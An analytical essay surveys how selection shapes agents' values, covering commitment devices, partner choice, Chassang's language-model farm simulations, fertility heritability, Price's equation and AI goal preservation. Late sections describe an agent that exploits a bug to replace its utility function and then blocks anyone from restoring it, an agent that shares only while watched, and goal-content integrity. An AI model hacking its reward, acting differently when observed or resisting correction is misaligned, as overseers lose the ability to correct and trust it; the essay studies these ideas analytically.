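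*Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) calls such mutual recognition a "secret handshake". When every preference is allowed and visible, newcomers of this kind can upset any outcome that wastes payoff. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya reached a similar conclusion in 2007 for games with finitely many actions. According to Wang and Wu's summary of that work in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2026), only outcomes that waste no payoff can survive when preferences are perfectly visible, and self-interested behaviour is robust when they are completely hidden. Similar restrictions apply when preferences are almost perfectly visible or almost completely hidden.

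The handshake works only while outsiders can't fake it. In the fighting game, an impostor that passed as a peaceful newcomer could fight a partner that yields and earn 4 instead of 2. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) models the ability to deceive as evolving along with preferences. Under some further assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. The gain here is 2, so the effective cost of posing as a peaceful newcomer would have to be more than 2.

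### Whether a planner can bind itself

A payoff-maximiser loses to a known fighter because it can't make a believable threat. It might solve this by removing its own ability to back down. In the economist Thomas Schelling's example, a driver tears off the steering wheel so that an oncoming driver has to swerve. *A commitment account of norm externalisation* defines a commitment as a signal, sent before the game, that makes an action relatively more worthwhile for the sender and leads others to expect that action. Reputation can have the same effect as tearing off the wheel, if an agent would lose more in future dealings by breaking its word than it would gain today.

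Suppose any planner can visibly bind itself by handing its decision to a machine that always fights. A bound planner gets 4 units against an unbound rival, as a fighter would, and the rival gets 0. Two bound planners get −1 each, and two unbound planners get 2/3 each. In the symmetric equilibrium of this game, each planner binds itself with probability 10/13 and earns 2/13 of a unit on average. Planners with this option therefore end up in the same position as the earlier mixture of fighters and payoff-maximisers.

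If some natural fighters join this population, planners bind themselves less often, and the total share of agents certain to fight stays at 10/13. Everyone earns 2/13 of a unit, so selection no longer favours enjoying a fight. An art lover bound to fight would act like a natural fighter in every dispute but spend its winnings on art.

This works only if planners bind themselves before they know whom they will face. A planner that already knows its rival is a fighter gains nothing by binding itself, because yielding gets it 0 and fighting gets it −1. If planners could recognise fighters before deciding whether to bind themselves, they would yield to fighters and use their machines only against each other. Fighters would then spread to about 79 per cent of the population, slightly more than if nobody could bind itself. To get a fighter's advantage, a planner has to be committed as early as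 a fighter is by nature, and in a way that others can check.

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, studied a commitment device that is open to everyone but attractive only to some. In their model, people use AI systems to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for them. People meet at random and can't see each other's preferences, but they can see which AI the other person uses. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Selfish people want only material payoff. Conditional cooperators also enjoy mutual cooperation, so they cooperate if they think the other person is likely enough to do the same.

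In Ao and Wu's illustrative figures, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. Mutual cooperation also gives conditional cooperators a pleasure worth another 3, which does not count towards their fitness. Without AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half the population.

Suppose conditional cooperators make up 40 per cent of the population. Without AI, everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1. With AI, 70 per cent of the conditional cooperators choose the moral AI, and other conditional cooperators cooperate in response. Selfish people keep the unconstrained AI and take advantage of anyone bound to cooperate. Conditional cooperators now average about 1.3, and selfish people about 2.1. Both groups do better than before, but selfish people do much better, so their share grows.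 Conditional cooperators decline until they are a sixth of the population, by which point nobody uses the moral AI.

Committing to fight makes a rival back down, but committing to cooperate lets a selfish rival take advantage. Selfish people in the model could buy the same commitment device, but they don't want it. Making a commitment available to everyone therefore doesn't make values neutral unless agents with different values have equal reason to use it.

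Ao and Wu also found that making the AI harder to see can slow this process. If people can see each other's AI only half the time, conditional cooperators stop declining at a third of the population instead of a sixth, because the moral AI stops being worthwhile sooner. Letting people refuse to deal with each other can have a larger effect. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Even selfish people use it, because otherwise they would have no partners. Both types get 3, so selection between them stops. But in other equilibria selfish people still do better, and the model does not determine which equilibrium a population will reach.

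### Choosing partners and refusing trade

A reputation for fighting is less useful when others can choose their partners. A payoff-maximiser paired with a known fighter gets nothing, while two payoff-maximisers that toss a coin get 2 units each on average. Payoff-maximisers will therefore pair up, leaving the fighters to pair with one another and get −1 each.

Wang and Wu analysed partner choice for a wide range of preferences and games. In their model, partners can coordinate their actions, for instance by tossing a coin. A set of pairings is stable if no two agents would both prefer to leave their partners for each other. When preferences are visible, selfish agents can fall behind because they can't always sustain the behaviour that would earn the pair the most. Agents that care only about the pair's total payoff can also fall behind, because they may accept a very small share of it.

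Two other kinds of preference do at least as well as any competitor. *Morally constrained selfish* agents want first to maximise their pair's total payoff and then to get as much of it as they can for themselves. If two of them are getting too little from their current partners, they can leave, pair up with each other and share a larger total equally. *Parochial efficient* agents get satisfaction only from partners of their own type, and want to maximise the pair's total payoff when matched with one.

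When preferences are hidden, only the parochial type keeps its advantage in general. A morally constrained selfish agent may hesitate to leave a bad partner, because the next one might only be pretending to be the same type. A parochial agent has nothing to lose by leaving, since it gets no satisfaction from a partner of another type. Wang and Wu model only which pairings would last, not how agents find their partners.

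*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) asks whether choosing trading partners could protect a value that directly slows growth. The agents are farms. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and each needs a partner with the other crop to make beer. A farm can send some of its beer to humans and invest the rest in expansion. Each farm follows a *constitution*, a short list of written principles that potential partners can read before agreeing to trade. A new farm inherits the constitution of the farm that founded it, so farms that give beer away spread more slowly, all else being equal.

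Farms that simply share with humans lose out to selfish ones. Farms that share and also refuse to trade with selfish partners can keep selfish farms out for a while. But when everyone shares, a farm that has dropped the refusal rule does as well as one that keeps it. The rule can therefore disappear by drift, and selfish farms can then invade.

Chassang proved that a stricter rule can prevent this. Farms that follow it also refuse to trade with farms that lack the rule, so any farm that drops it loses its trading partners. A population of such *norm enforcers* can drive out any small group of newcomers, but it is less secure if random mutations keep producing new constitutions. Suppose that norm enforcers send half their beer to humans. Selfish farms will then grow faster once they make up just over a third of the population, because they trade with one another and give nothing away. If mutations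 are very rare and equally likely in both directions, a population of ten will spend about 0.2 per cent of its time under norm enforcement in the long run.

*Pragmatic* norm enforcers share and shun others only when they are common enough to sustain it, and otherwise act selfishly. Under certain conditions, if farms can only be pragmatic or selfish, the population consists entirely of pragmatic farms at least half the time. This resembles the Eudaimonians' plan to expand first and create happy lives later, except that the farms wait for a large enough majority rather than for the end of the race.

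Chassang also ran simulations in which a language model made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds and revised their constitutions after each round. All the farms in a run began with the same constitution, and Chassang ran each version ten times.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Total beer sent to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
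| Share, and refuse selfish partners | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Norm enforcers sent humans hardly more beer in total than farms with the simpler refusal rule, because they turned down so many trades. Sharing declined over time under all four constitutions, so the rules slowed the loss of the value without stopping it. Very frequent revisions to the constitutions in each run also sped up the changes.

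Chassang's farms can always read their partners' constitutions, which Chassang regards as one of the model's strongest assumptions. A real agent might not always follow the constitution it publishes. Farms could judge partners by their past choices instead, but a patient planner with other aims could share its beer as long as its partners were watching. It would then grow no faster than a farm that shared sincerely, and selection would favour neither.

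## Whether selection ends in agents that value reproduction or intelligence itself

If selection acts on planners for long enough, they might all end up wanting the same thing. Hanson expects them to want descendants, and the philosopher Nick Land expects them to want intelligence. On either view, an art-loving agent's values would eventually disappear, however well it planned.

### Hanson's forecast

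Hanson's 1997 forecast was mainly about patience and risk. He drew on a 1992 paper in which Blume and Easley studied investors who reproduce asexually, as bacteria do. Selection among them favours logarithmic utility, as much patience as possible, and beliefs closer to the truth than those of their rivals. Sexual reproduction favours less patience, because each child carries only half of a parent's genes. In a stable population, people should on average halve the weight they give a benefit for each generation they have to wait for it. Hanson thought that people would get better at exchanging information by means other than sex, and that selection would then favour the longer horizon of asexual reproduction. He predicted a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", where Bayesians are people who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. In *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences*,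 Hanson (2003) repeated the prediction about patience after Blume and Easley had generalised their results.

This forecast doesn't specify why the patient investors want their wealth. Another member of the mailing list suggested that reproduction is the only value in evolutionary terms, and that everything else is a belief about how to reproduce. In *Re: Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) answered that this depends on whether genes can directly code for wanting to dominate the population in the long run. He wrote that this has so far been too abstract, and that organisms have instead had more direct values that lead to the same result. If some of these are equivalent to the abstract value, he added, evolution might never take "the final abstract step".

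Such equivalence does not require foresight. When someone doubted that children think about the future, Hanson replied that they don't have to, because selection depends only on what they do, and they spend almost all their time learning, which helps them later. A critic also suggested that which value looks stable depends on how the theorist defines success. Hanson saw little freedom in that choice and challenged the critic to derive a different result from another measure.

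By 2021, Hanson had come to expect that, given enough further evolution, our descendants will know "that they simply value more descendants" (*On Evolved Values*). He argues that selection favours brains that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants relative to their rivals. They need to behave this way only in the environments where selection took place, and humans do so through a jumble of habits and desires that they poorly understand. Hanson argues that a simple, abstract value would be a better guide in varied and changing environments. For example, if settlers learned to copy their own minds, an appetite for sex would not help them decide how many copies to make, but a desire for descendants would.

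Hanson applies the forecast to both biological and artificial descendants, and to almost any form of society. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who influence it or win its approval. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection will favour those who please the mob. Communities that reproduce as units would come to value the reproduction of the community and its parts. Public spirit is at risk in all these societies. A person who builds a useful bridge may help everyone, but if the work leaves the builder with fewer descendants than rivals have, later generations will contain fewer people inclined to build bridges.

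The only way Hanson sees to avoid this outcome is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. This would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and it would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens. He also fears that a civilisation that kept its old values in a changing universe would slowly decay, and he does not think stopping evolution is worth that risk.

In a note added the same day, Hanson allowed that there may be many possible equilibria, and that in some of them the agents that reproduce most might also serve other values people care about. Chassang's farms are a small example, since a farm surrounded by norm enforcers does best by sharing its beer with humans. Hanson thought the conditions for such an equilibrium might be hard to maintain for long, and that the equilibrium could drift towards supporting different values.

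Hanson later changed his mind "somewhat" in *More On Evolved Values*, which compares the conscious mind to a press secretary trying to make a good impression. An agent might know at some level that it wants long-term evolutionary influence, but consciously profess something nobler. Different agents would profess different values to show which coalition they belong to, so the values professed in the far future might resemble ours more than he had thought. This changes his forecast of what our descendants will say more than his forecast of what they will do. But the more closely others can watch an agent's decisions, the harder it is for the agent to depart from its professed values without being accused of hypocrisy.

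### When a value has to be paid for

Although their conclusions differ, Hanson and Christiano both expect the agents that survive a long competition to behave, while it lasts, much as if they wanted descendants. Christiano's patient altruist fits Hanson's early reservation because it holds a different value that leads to equivalent behaviour. An art lover that expands now so that it can have galleries later also fits it.

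Hanson's argument about varied environments is strong against an agent with a jumble of appetites, but weak against this art lover. In any new situation, the art lover can ask which action would leave its line with the most resources in the end. That question is as abstract as asking which action would leave the most descendants, and the two will usually have the same answer while the competition lasts. If the settlers learn to copy minds, the art lover can work out how many copies to make just as well as the copy maker can.

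Where Hanson and Christiano part is over whether a value can wait. The bridge builder spends resources now, and so does anyone who is content, in Hanson's words, to achieve "the values that you now have". Christiano's altruist spends almost nothing on happy people until its share is safe. Suppose a value costs its holder a fraction *k* of its resources in each period, and competition lasts for *T* periods. Compared with a rival that has no such cost, the holder ends up with a relative size of

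(1 − *k*)^*T* ≈ e^(−*kT*).

When *kT* is far below 1, the value survives almost unchanged, as Christiano expects, and when *kT* is far above 1, the value nearly vanishes, as Hanson expects. For the art lover that spent 1 per cent of its resources on art in each of 500 periods, *kT* was 5, and the art lover fell to about 0.7 per cent of the copy maker's size. If an agent that postpones its value loses one part in a trillion of its resources per period, roughly Shulman's guess for the Eudaimonians' probes, the same decline takes about five trillion periods.

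The disagreement is therefore partly about *T*. Shulman's settlers stop competing when they run out of reachable galaxies. Hanson thinks only a deliberate halt to evolution would end the competition, and he doubts a halt would last. If he is right, even an agent that values art and postpones making any will never reach a time when it can safely start.

Samuelson and Swinkels's model seems to favour Hanson, because an agent that reads its evidence correctly does best if it values only success. But a taste in that model is a reward attached to an act at the moment of choice, and a plan to make art later does not work that way. Suppose the art lover values success at *V*, purely because success will let its line make art in the distant future. It will take an action with estimated benefit δ whenever

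*V*δ > 0,

which is the same as δ > 0 for any positive *V*. It makes exactly the choices of an agent that values success for its own sake, so selection cannot tell them apart.

The result changes if the art lover also enjoys music today. If a concert gives it a pleasure of *y*, it will attend whenever *y* + *V*δ > 0, even if this lowers its chance of success by up to *y*/*V*. With *y* = 0.1 and *V* = 1, it will accept a drop of up to 10 percentage points, and selection will work against its taste for concerts. If it cares a hundred times as much about the future, so that *V* = 100, it will accept a drop of only a tenth of a percentage point. If its estimates of δ are accurate and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average loss in its chance of success is (*y*/*V*)²/4, so raising *V* a hundredfold makes the loss ten thousand times smaller. The model supports Hanson only where another reward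 competes with reproduction when the agent chooses, and even then the effect may be tiny if the agent cares enough about the future.

### Intelligence as the final value

Bostrom treats survival, resources and better reasoning as means that are useful for almost any goal. Land thinks that under selection these means become the only goals that last, with the drive towards greater intelligence above the rest. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor formulates this position as a "Diagonality Thesis", which holds that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. Taylor's main objection is that theories of ideal reasoning don't specify a utility function, so an agent can have perfect beliefs, follow every rule of expected utility and still want to count grains of sand.

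This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence alone will change an agent's goals, but it is weaker against an argument from selection, since a mind can be possible and still lose to its competitors. Taylor also rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and doubts that real agents have neatly separate parts for beliefs and values.

Anthony Berglas argues in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* that selection favors machines whose only final goal is to exist. He imagines several superintelligent machines that make paperclips, one of which loses that goal through a random error and is left only with the aim of existing. Because it no longer uses resources to make paperclips, it gradually becomes better at existing than the others and displaces them. Berglas compares giving a machine an arbitrary goal to balancing a pencil on its point, which may stay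 up for a long time but will not right itself once it falls. He also expects the machines that improve their own minds fastest to win the most hardware, although he sees intelligence as a means to existence rather than the final goal.

The overhead in his example comes from making paperclips during the contest. A machine that waited until the contest was over would have almost no overhead, so it would be in the same position as Christiano's altruist.

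*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, describes a disadvantage that waiting might not remove. It grants that intelligence does not imply human morality and that minds with strange goals are possible. It disputes the idea that an intelligence able to reflect on and improve itself would remain bound to a simple goal left over from its training. "Paperclip", for example, is a human word for a piece of bent wire. As an agent's understanding of physics improves, it may stop describing the world in terms of wires and paper. It will then have to work out repeatedly what its goal refers to, which uses computing power. The essay argues that in a ruthless competition, agents that do this extra computation may lose to agents that pursue power and intelligence directly.

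Intelligence is also supposed to differ from a trait like a claw, which helps an animal in one way of life, because it helps in nearly all of them and can be used to produce more intelligence. So, on this view, an agent that fills space with copies of one object has stopped improving, and better agents will eventually overrun it.

The translation probably wouldn't be much of a burden, however. While rivals remain, the paperclip maker needs to know only that more matter and energy will let it make more paperclips, whatever paperclips turn out to be in the new physics. It can work out the details later. It may need a rough idea earlier, to avoid destroying something it will want or to decide how much risk to take, but a rough idea is easy to form. The essay concedes that an agent can pursue something as a means almost as easily as for its own sake, but argues that selection also tests whether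 an agent's motives survive reflection and surprises that nobody could foresee. The dispute is then less about how much an odd goal would hold an agent back than about whether the goal would stay the same.

Valuing intelligence for its own sake can also slow an agent's growth. Suppose an agent spends a share *c* of its income on improving its mind and the rest on expansion, and its growth rate per period is 8 per cent × *c*(1 − *c*). Growth is fastest, at 2 per cent, when it spends half on each. An agent that values intelligence for itself might spend 60 per cent on its mind and grow at 1.92 per cent. After 5,000 periods it would be only about 2 per cent of the size of a rival that started equal but treated intelligence as a means. Selection would therefore disfavour a love of intelligence, as it would a love of music, beyond the point where more intelligence helps an agent to multiply.

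Samuelson and Swinkels's reasoning suggests that selection could favour a love of learning for its own sake. Nobody knows in advance what research will turn up, and agents might regularly underestimate how useful it will be. A taste for learning would then correct their mistake, as a taste for food corrects an animal's poor judgement of its diet. This partly supports Land's followers, since it explains how curiosity could survive among capable agents. But it supports only a taste of limited strength alongside other values, and an agent that judged the benefits of research correctly on average would not need this taste.

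Competition might also end before selection has time to work. A machine with a simple goal could gain a decisive lead, disable its rivals and bring about a lock-in. The essay calls this the real crux, and answers that the winner would have to keep thinking in order to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it could not predict. That is a good reason to expect the winner to stay intelligent, but not to expect it to value intelligence for itself. With no rivals left, it could use its surplus to make paperclips without losing ground.

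The essay also appeals to human history. An alien would not take the Large Hadron Collider for a way of storing calories or attracting mates. The essay suggests that an old drive to explore the next valley grew into physics and spaceflight as general intelligence acted on it, and it predicts that machines' goals will grow in a similar way. The human examples show that clever animals can develop strange new aims, but people acquired these aims through culture and reflection, and there is little sign that physicists have more children than their neighbours. The essay lists monasteries and birth control among human inventions, and neither helps people reproduce.

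### Selection for wanting children

Measurement can partly answer whether selection now favours people who want children. People in rich countries have almost complete control over how many children they have, so differences in what they want can affect reproduction more directly than they once did. Selection can act on those differences only if children inherit them. *Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, and researchers often estimate it by comparing identical and non-identical twins.

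*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews this evidence. Selection tends to use up inherited differences in fertility, and the heritability of fertility was low before birth rates fell. Among Danish women born between 1870 and 1910, heritability rose from near zero to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during the demographic transition. Most estimates for modern populations lie between 0.2 and 0.4. One American study found a median heritability of 0.33 for fertility, and between 0.24 and 0.76 for people's desires, ideals and expectations about it.

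The last range is the most relevant to values, because it suggests that people partly inherit how many children they want. But Collins and Page do not say which inherited traits raise fertility. A liking for children may be one, but they also mention conscientiousness, physiology and the ability to gather the resources that attract a mate. Even if selection favours a liking for children, that liking is a proxy for the desire to have descendants. Someone who loves babies may not care how many descendants they will have in a thousand years, which Hanson expects people eventually to care about.

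Larger families seem to leave more descendants, at least over two generations. A study that Collins and Page cite found that the same genetic influences affect how many children and how many grandchildren people have. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reports that nobody has found evidence that small families improve long-term reproduction by raising better-educated children who go on to have more children of their own.

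Collins and Page put heritability into the United Nations' method of forecasting population. In the standard method, a country's fertility falls and then fluctuates around a long-run average. They replaced this final stage with a rule from animal breeding. If *f* is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the number of children in the family of the average child, then fertility changes in each five-year step by

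(*h*²/*g*)(θ − *f*),

apart from random fluctuations. Here *h*² is heritability, which they set at 0.3, and *g* is the number of steps in a generation, which they set at 6.

θ is larger than *f* because large families contain more children. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random counts, and θ is then always *f* + 1. If women have two children on average, the average child grows up in a family of three. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3/6 = 0.05 children every five years, or 0.3 per generation, and it does so from any starting level.

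| Median projection for 2095–2100 | Standard method | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Children per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Children per woman, North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population in 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

In a forecast that includes heritability, the chance that world population stabilises this century is below 5 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in an earlier one that used the standard method. Collins and Page warn that new technology or new ways of living could delay the rise or change its speed.

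*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models how new lifestyles affect fertility. In the model, people get their preferences about family size from their parents and pick up lifestyles from a wider circle. While everyone has a large family, people who would prefer a small one have nobody to imitate, so fertility stays high. Once a low-fertility lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly among those who prefer it, and fertility falls. People who still prefer large families then make up more of each generation, and fertility recovers. But if new lifestyles keep arriving fast enough, fertility can stay low.

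A simple example shows how quickly fertility could recover. Suppose 10 per cent of women have 1.5 daughters each on average, the rest have 0.75, and daughters have families as large as their mothers did. After three generations, women with large families are 47 per cent of the total, and the average has risen from about 0.8 daughters to 1.1. Now suppose that in each generation half the daughters from large families adopt a new lifestyle and have small families instead. Each woman with a large family then has on average only 0.75 daughters who also have large families, and such women never become common.

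Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, showed that new lifestyles are not even necessary for a lasting decline. Let *F* be the number of daughters of a high-fertility woman, and *p* the probability that each daughter takes after her. If no daughters of low-fertility women switch the other way, the high-fertility type shrinks whenever

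*p* × *F* < 1.

In a numerical example, daughters can switch between the high-fertility and low-fertility groups in either direction. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average, 80 per cent of whom are also high-fertility. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters on average, 75 per cent of whom are also low-fertility. Daughters clearly resemble their mothers, but the population eventually shrinks by about 1.3 per cent per generation.

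This objection is strong against forecasts of endless population growth but weaker against the claim that selection favours wanting children. In the same example, the high-fertility type settles at about three quarters of the shrinking population, compared with about 56 per cent if the switching were the same but fertility did not differ. Selection therefore makes the type more common, but imperfect copying prevents it from becoming the whole population.

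Arenberg and colleagues also doubt that any large group will keep its fertility high. They studied 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60 per cent of the world's births. In 46 of them, women born in the late 1980s had fewer children by the age of 30, on average, than women born in the early 1950s. In India the number fell in all 16 groups they defined by region, religion, schooling and rural or urban residence. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but fertility in both groups was about 20 per cent lower among women born in the 1970s than among those born in the 1940s. They also point out that Collins and Page's equation makes fertility rise everywhere after the transition, whereas in developed countries it has fallen over the past half-century.

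The strength of family resemblance in fertility is also uncertain. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports that early research on the British upper classes found correlations of only 0.04 to 0.21 between mothers' and daughters' fertility. Kolk and colleagues describe such correlations as substantial and growing. But *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, a large study of France, found that after adjustment for social and economic differences, the link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for women born in the late 1920s. Most earlier studies of other developed countries had found a stable or growing link, so France may be unusual, or the difference may come from the methods.

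Hanson doubts that selection will soon reverse the fall in birth rates. In *How Long Will Population Fall?* he finds it suspicious that no such reversal came during the centuries when the Greek and Roman empires declined, or during the last few centuries of falling fertility. One of the researchers who made the heritability projections replied that anyone who expects culture to keep fertility low must explain how it can keep cancelling an effect that accumulates with every generation. Hanson's doubt is compatible with his long-run forecast, which sets no date and requires only enough selection. He also does not think a recovery would stop people's values from changing. If high-fertility groups such as the Amish replaced everyone else, he would expect their culture to drift as well, unless they managed to limit change better than other societies have.

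## How values are copied and whether agents protect them

In the fertility examples, selection made large families more common while imperfect copying made them rarer. George Price, a former chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found an equation that separates the two effects. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

Here *z* measures some trait in each parent, and *z̄* is its average in the population. A parent's relative fitness, *w*, is its share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one, so the average of *w* is 1. Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between a parent and the average of its offspring.

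The *selection term*, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The *transmission term*, E(*w*Δ*z*), is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, with more weight on parents that have more offspring. A trait becomes more common because those who have it multiply faster, or because offspring have more of it than their parents.

Suppose there are two art lovers and two copy makers, and let *z* be 1 for an agent that loves art and 0 for one that doesn't. Each art lover leaves one successor and each copy maker leaves three. The selection term is then −0.25, and if every successor wants what its parent wanted, the art lovers' share falls from a half to a quarter. If one of the copy makers' six successors loves art instead, the transmission term is +0.125, and three of the eight successors are art lovers.

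The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is true of any population but cannot be used alone to predict anything. Some critics compare it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to be told this. The equation also does not identify causes, since a value that spreads only because it occurs alongside better engines still has a positive selection term.

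If planners' values don't affect their fitness and aren't correlated with anything that does, the selection term is zero on average, but chance will still make it positive in some generations and negative in others. Gardner removes this chance variation by using each parent's expected number of offspring instead of the actual number. Without selection, only transmission and random drift can change the mix of values.

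For genes, the transmission term is usually close to zero, so biologists who see a trait change steadily in one direction look for selection. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows that this inference fails for anything people learn from one another. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones. Songs became simpler in three different cases, and the graphs look almost identical. In the first, learners preferred teachers with simple songs and copied them accurately. In the second, learners picked teachers at random but forgot the surprising parts. In the third, learners preferred virtuosos with complicated songs, but songs still became simpler because learners forgot more than they gained from their choice of teacher.

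### Three populations of planners

Suppose nearly everyone in a population has value A, and each new agent has a one in a million chance of having value B by mistake. Agents with value B multiply 0.1 per cent more slowly. Write *u* for the error rate, *s* for the disadvantage and *x* for the share of agents with value B. While *x* is small, errors add about *u* to it in each generation and selection removes about *sx*. The two balance when

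*x* = *u*/*s* = 0.000001/0.001 = 0.1 per cent.

Biologists call this mutation–selection balance. Errors never stop, but selection removes deviants as fast as errors produce them. A disadvantage to deviants that is far too small to notice is enough to keep 99.9 per cent of the population holding A indefinitely. *Deleterious mutation/epimutation–selection balance with and without inbreeding* covers the genetic version, which also has to allow for organisms that carry two copies of each gene.

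Without that disadvantage, the same errors accumulate. If no agent ever switches back from B to A, deviants make up about 10 per cent of the population after 100,000 generations and half after 700,000. To keep them below 0.1 per cent for a million generations without selection, agents would have to cut the error rate from one in a million to one in a billion.

Errors usually run in both directions, though not equally often. Suppose selection favours neither value, and mistakes that turn A into B are ten times as common as mistakes that turn B into A. If the two error rates are *a* and *b*, and A's share is *p*, then A loses *ap* per generation and gains *b*(1 − *p*). These are equal when

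*p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*) = 1/11,

or about 9 per cent. A's share will approach this level whether it starts at 1 per cent or 99. *An Experimentally Informed Evolutionary Model Improves Phylogenetic Fit to Divergent Lactamase Homologs* uses the same reasoning for codons, the three-letter units of genetic code. If all codons were equally fit, mutation rates alone would determine how common each one became.

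In this population, the eventual mix of values depends on which copying mistakes are easy to make, not on the founders' values or on how useful a value is. If agents miscopy complicated values as simple ones more often than the reverse, as Nettle's singers do with songs, most of the population will end up with simple values. This may take a very long time, however. With error rates of 1 per cent from A to B and 0.1 per cent from B to A, a population that starts out entirely A is half B after about 72 generations. With rates a million times lower, this takes more than 70 million generations.

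Neutral values barely change when copying is nearly perfect. If one copy in a trillion goes wrong, fewer than one line in a million will have changed its values after a million generations. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* models the limiting case, in which any mix of types stays as it is because there is no selection, mutation or migration. Chance can still remove types from a small population. *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* explains that, without selection, the variety in a population depends on how fast new variants arise and how fast random drift eliminates them. Agents that copy their values accurately would gain few new values to replace the ones they lost.

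Planning therefore removes some of the selection that keeps values stable. An animal that inherits too weak an appetite eats badly and leaves fewer young. But if a patient agent that loves art produces a successor that wants music instead, the successor expands just as fast as its siblings, and selection doesn't remove the change. Selection still removes some errors, such as one that leaves a successor caring only about the next half hour, so it keeps planners patient but doesn't preserve their love of art. Unlike animals, though, planners may have a reason to prevent such errors themselves.

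### Why an agent would keep its values

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it. Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity*. For example, an agent that loves art would expect successors that love sport to fill their territory with stadiums instead of galleries. It judges that future by its current values, so it will try to make sure that its successors love art. The argument covers only terminal values, since an agent should be willing to drop a plan or a subgoal when it learns of a better one.

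In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when the argument holds. In their model, each action does something in the world and also chooses the agent's utility function for the next step. They make self-modification as easy as possible by letting the agent choose any utility function. They conclude that this freedom is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges the whole future by its current utility function.

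An agent may change its values by accident if it doesn't foresee how its actions will affect them, or on purpose if it does foresee this but judges the future by whatever values it will have then. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. If it judges success by the new function, it no longer needs to play chess and only has to stop anyone from changing the function back.

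*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had similarly concluded that an agent that evaluates changes by looking forward in time will not choose to modify its utility function. It cites the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such a program could change its goals only after proving that the change was useful according to its current goals.

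### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and overnight she will stop wanting the wall to be blue unless she presses a button on the first day. She spends the first day painting, as her goal requires, and doesn't press the button. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but she no longer has the goal, so there seems to be no time at which she fails by a goal she has.

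In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic argued that Marian is instrumentally irrational when she decides not to press the button. People are irrational in this sense when they fail to take the necessary means to a goal, not when they fail to reach it. When Marian decides, she still wants a blue wall, and she can see that she won't get one unless she goes on wanting it. Southan and his co-authors had anticipated this kind of objection. They accept that it would normally be irrational to throw away something one will need later, such as the paint, but they make an exception when the thing thrown away is the goal itself.

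Much of the disagreement is about what having a goal involves. Write *V*₀ for an agent's present values, *V*t for the values it will have in period *t*, and *s*t for the state of the world in that period. An agent might try to maximise either of these sums:

Σ *V*₀(*s*t) or Σ *V*t(*s*t), over all future periods.

Suppose an art lover can make 10 units of art in each of the next 100 periods, and a button would make it love cakes from the second period on. If it maximises the sum that uses *V*₀, keeping its values is worth 1,000 units and pressing the button is worth 10, so it doesn't press the button. If it cares only about the current period, it gets 10 either way and has no reason to prefer either option. If it maximises the sum that uses *V*t, it will look for a button that makes it love whatever is easiest to get, as the chess player did.

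Values that cover the whole future therefore avoid the timing problem, at least for an agent that acts to maximise them. Southan replied to critics that the paper's conclusion is only that rationality alone does not forbid an agent, however alien, from dropping a goal. Southan did not predict that agents will abandon their goals, and granted that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. Southan also found it plausible that people will build AI systems whose preferences lead them to preserve those same preferences.

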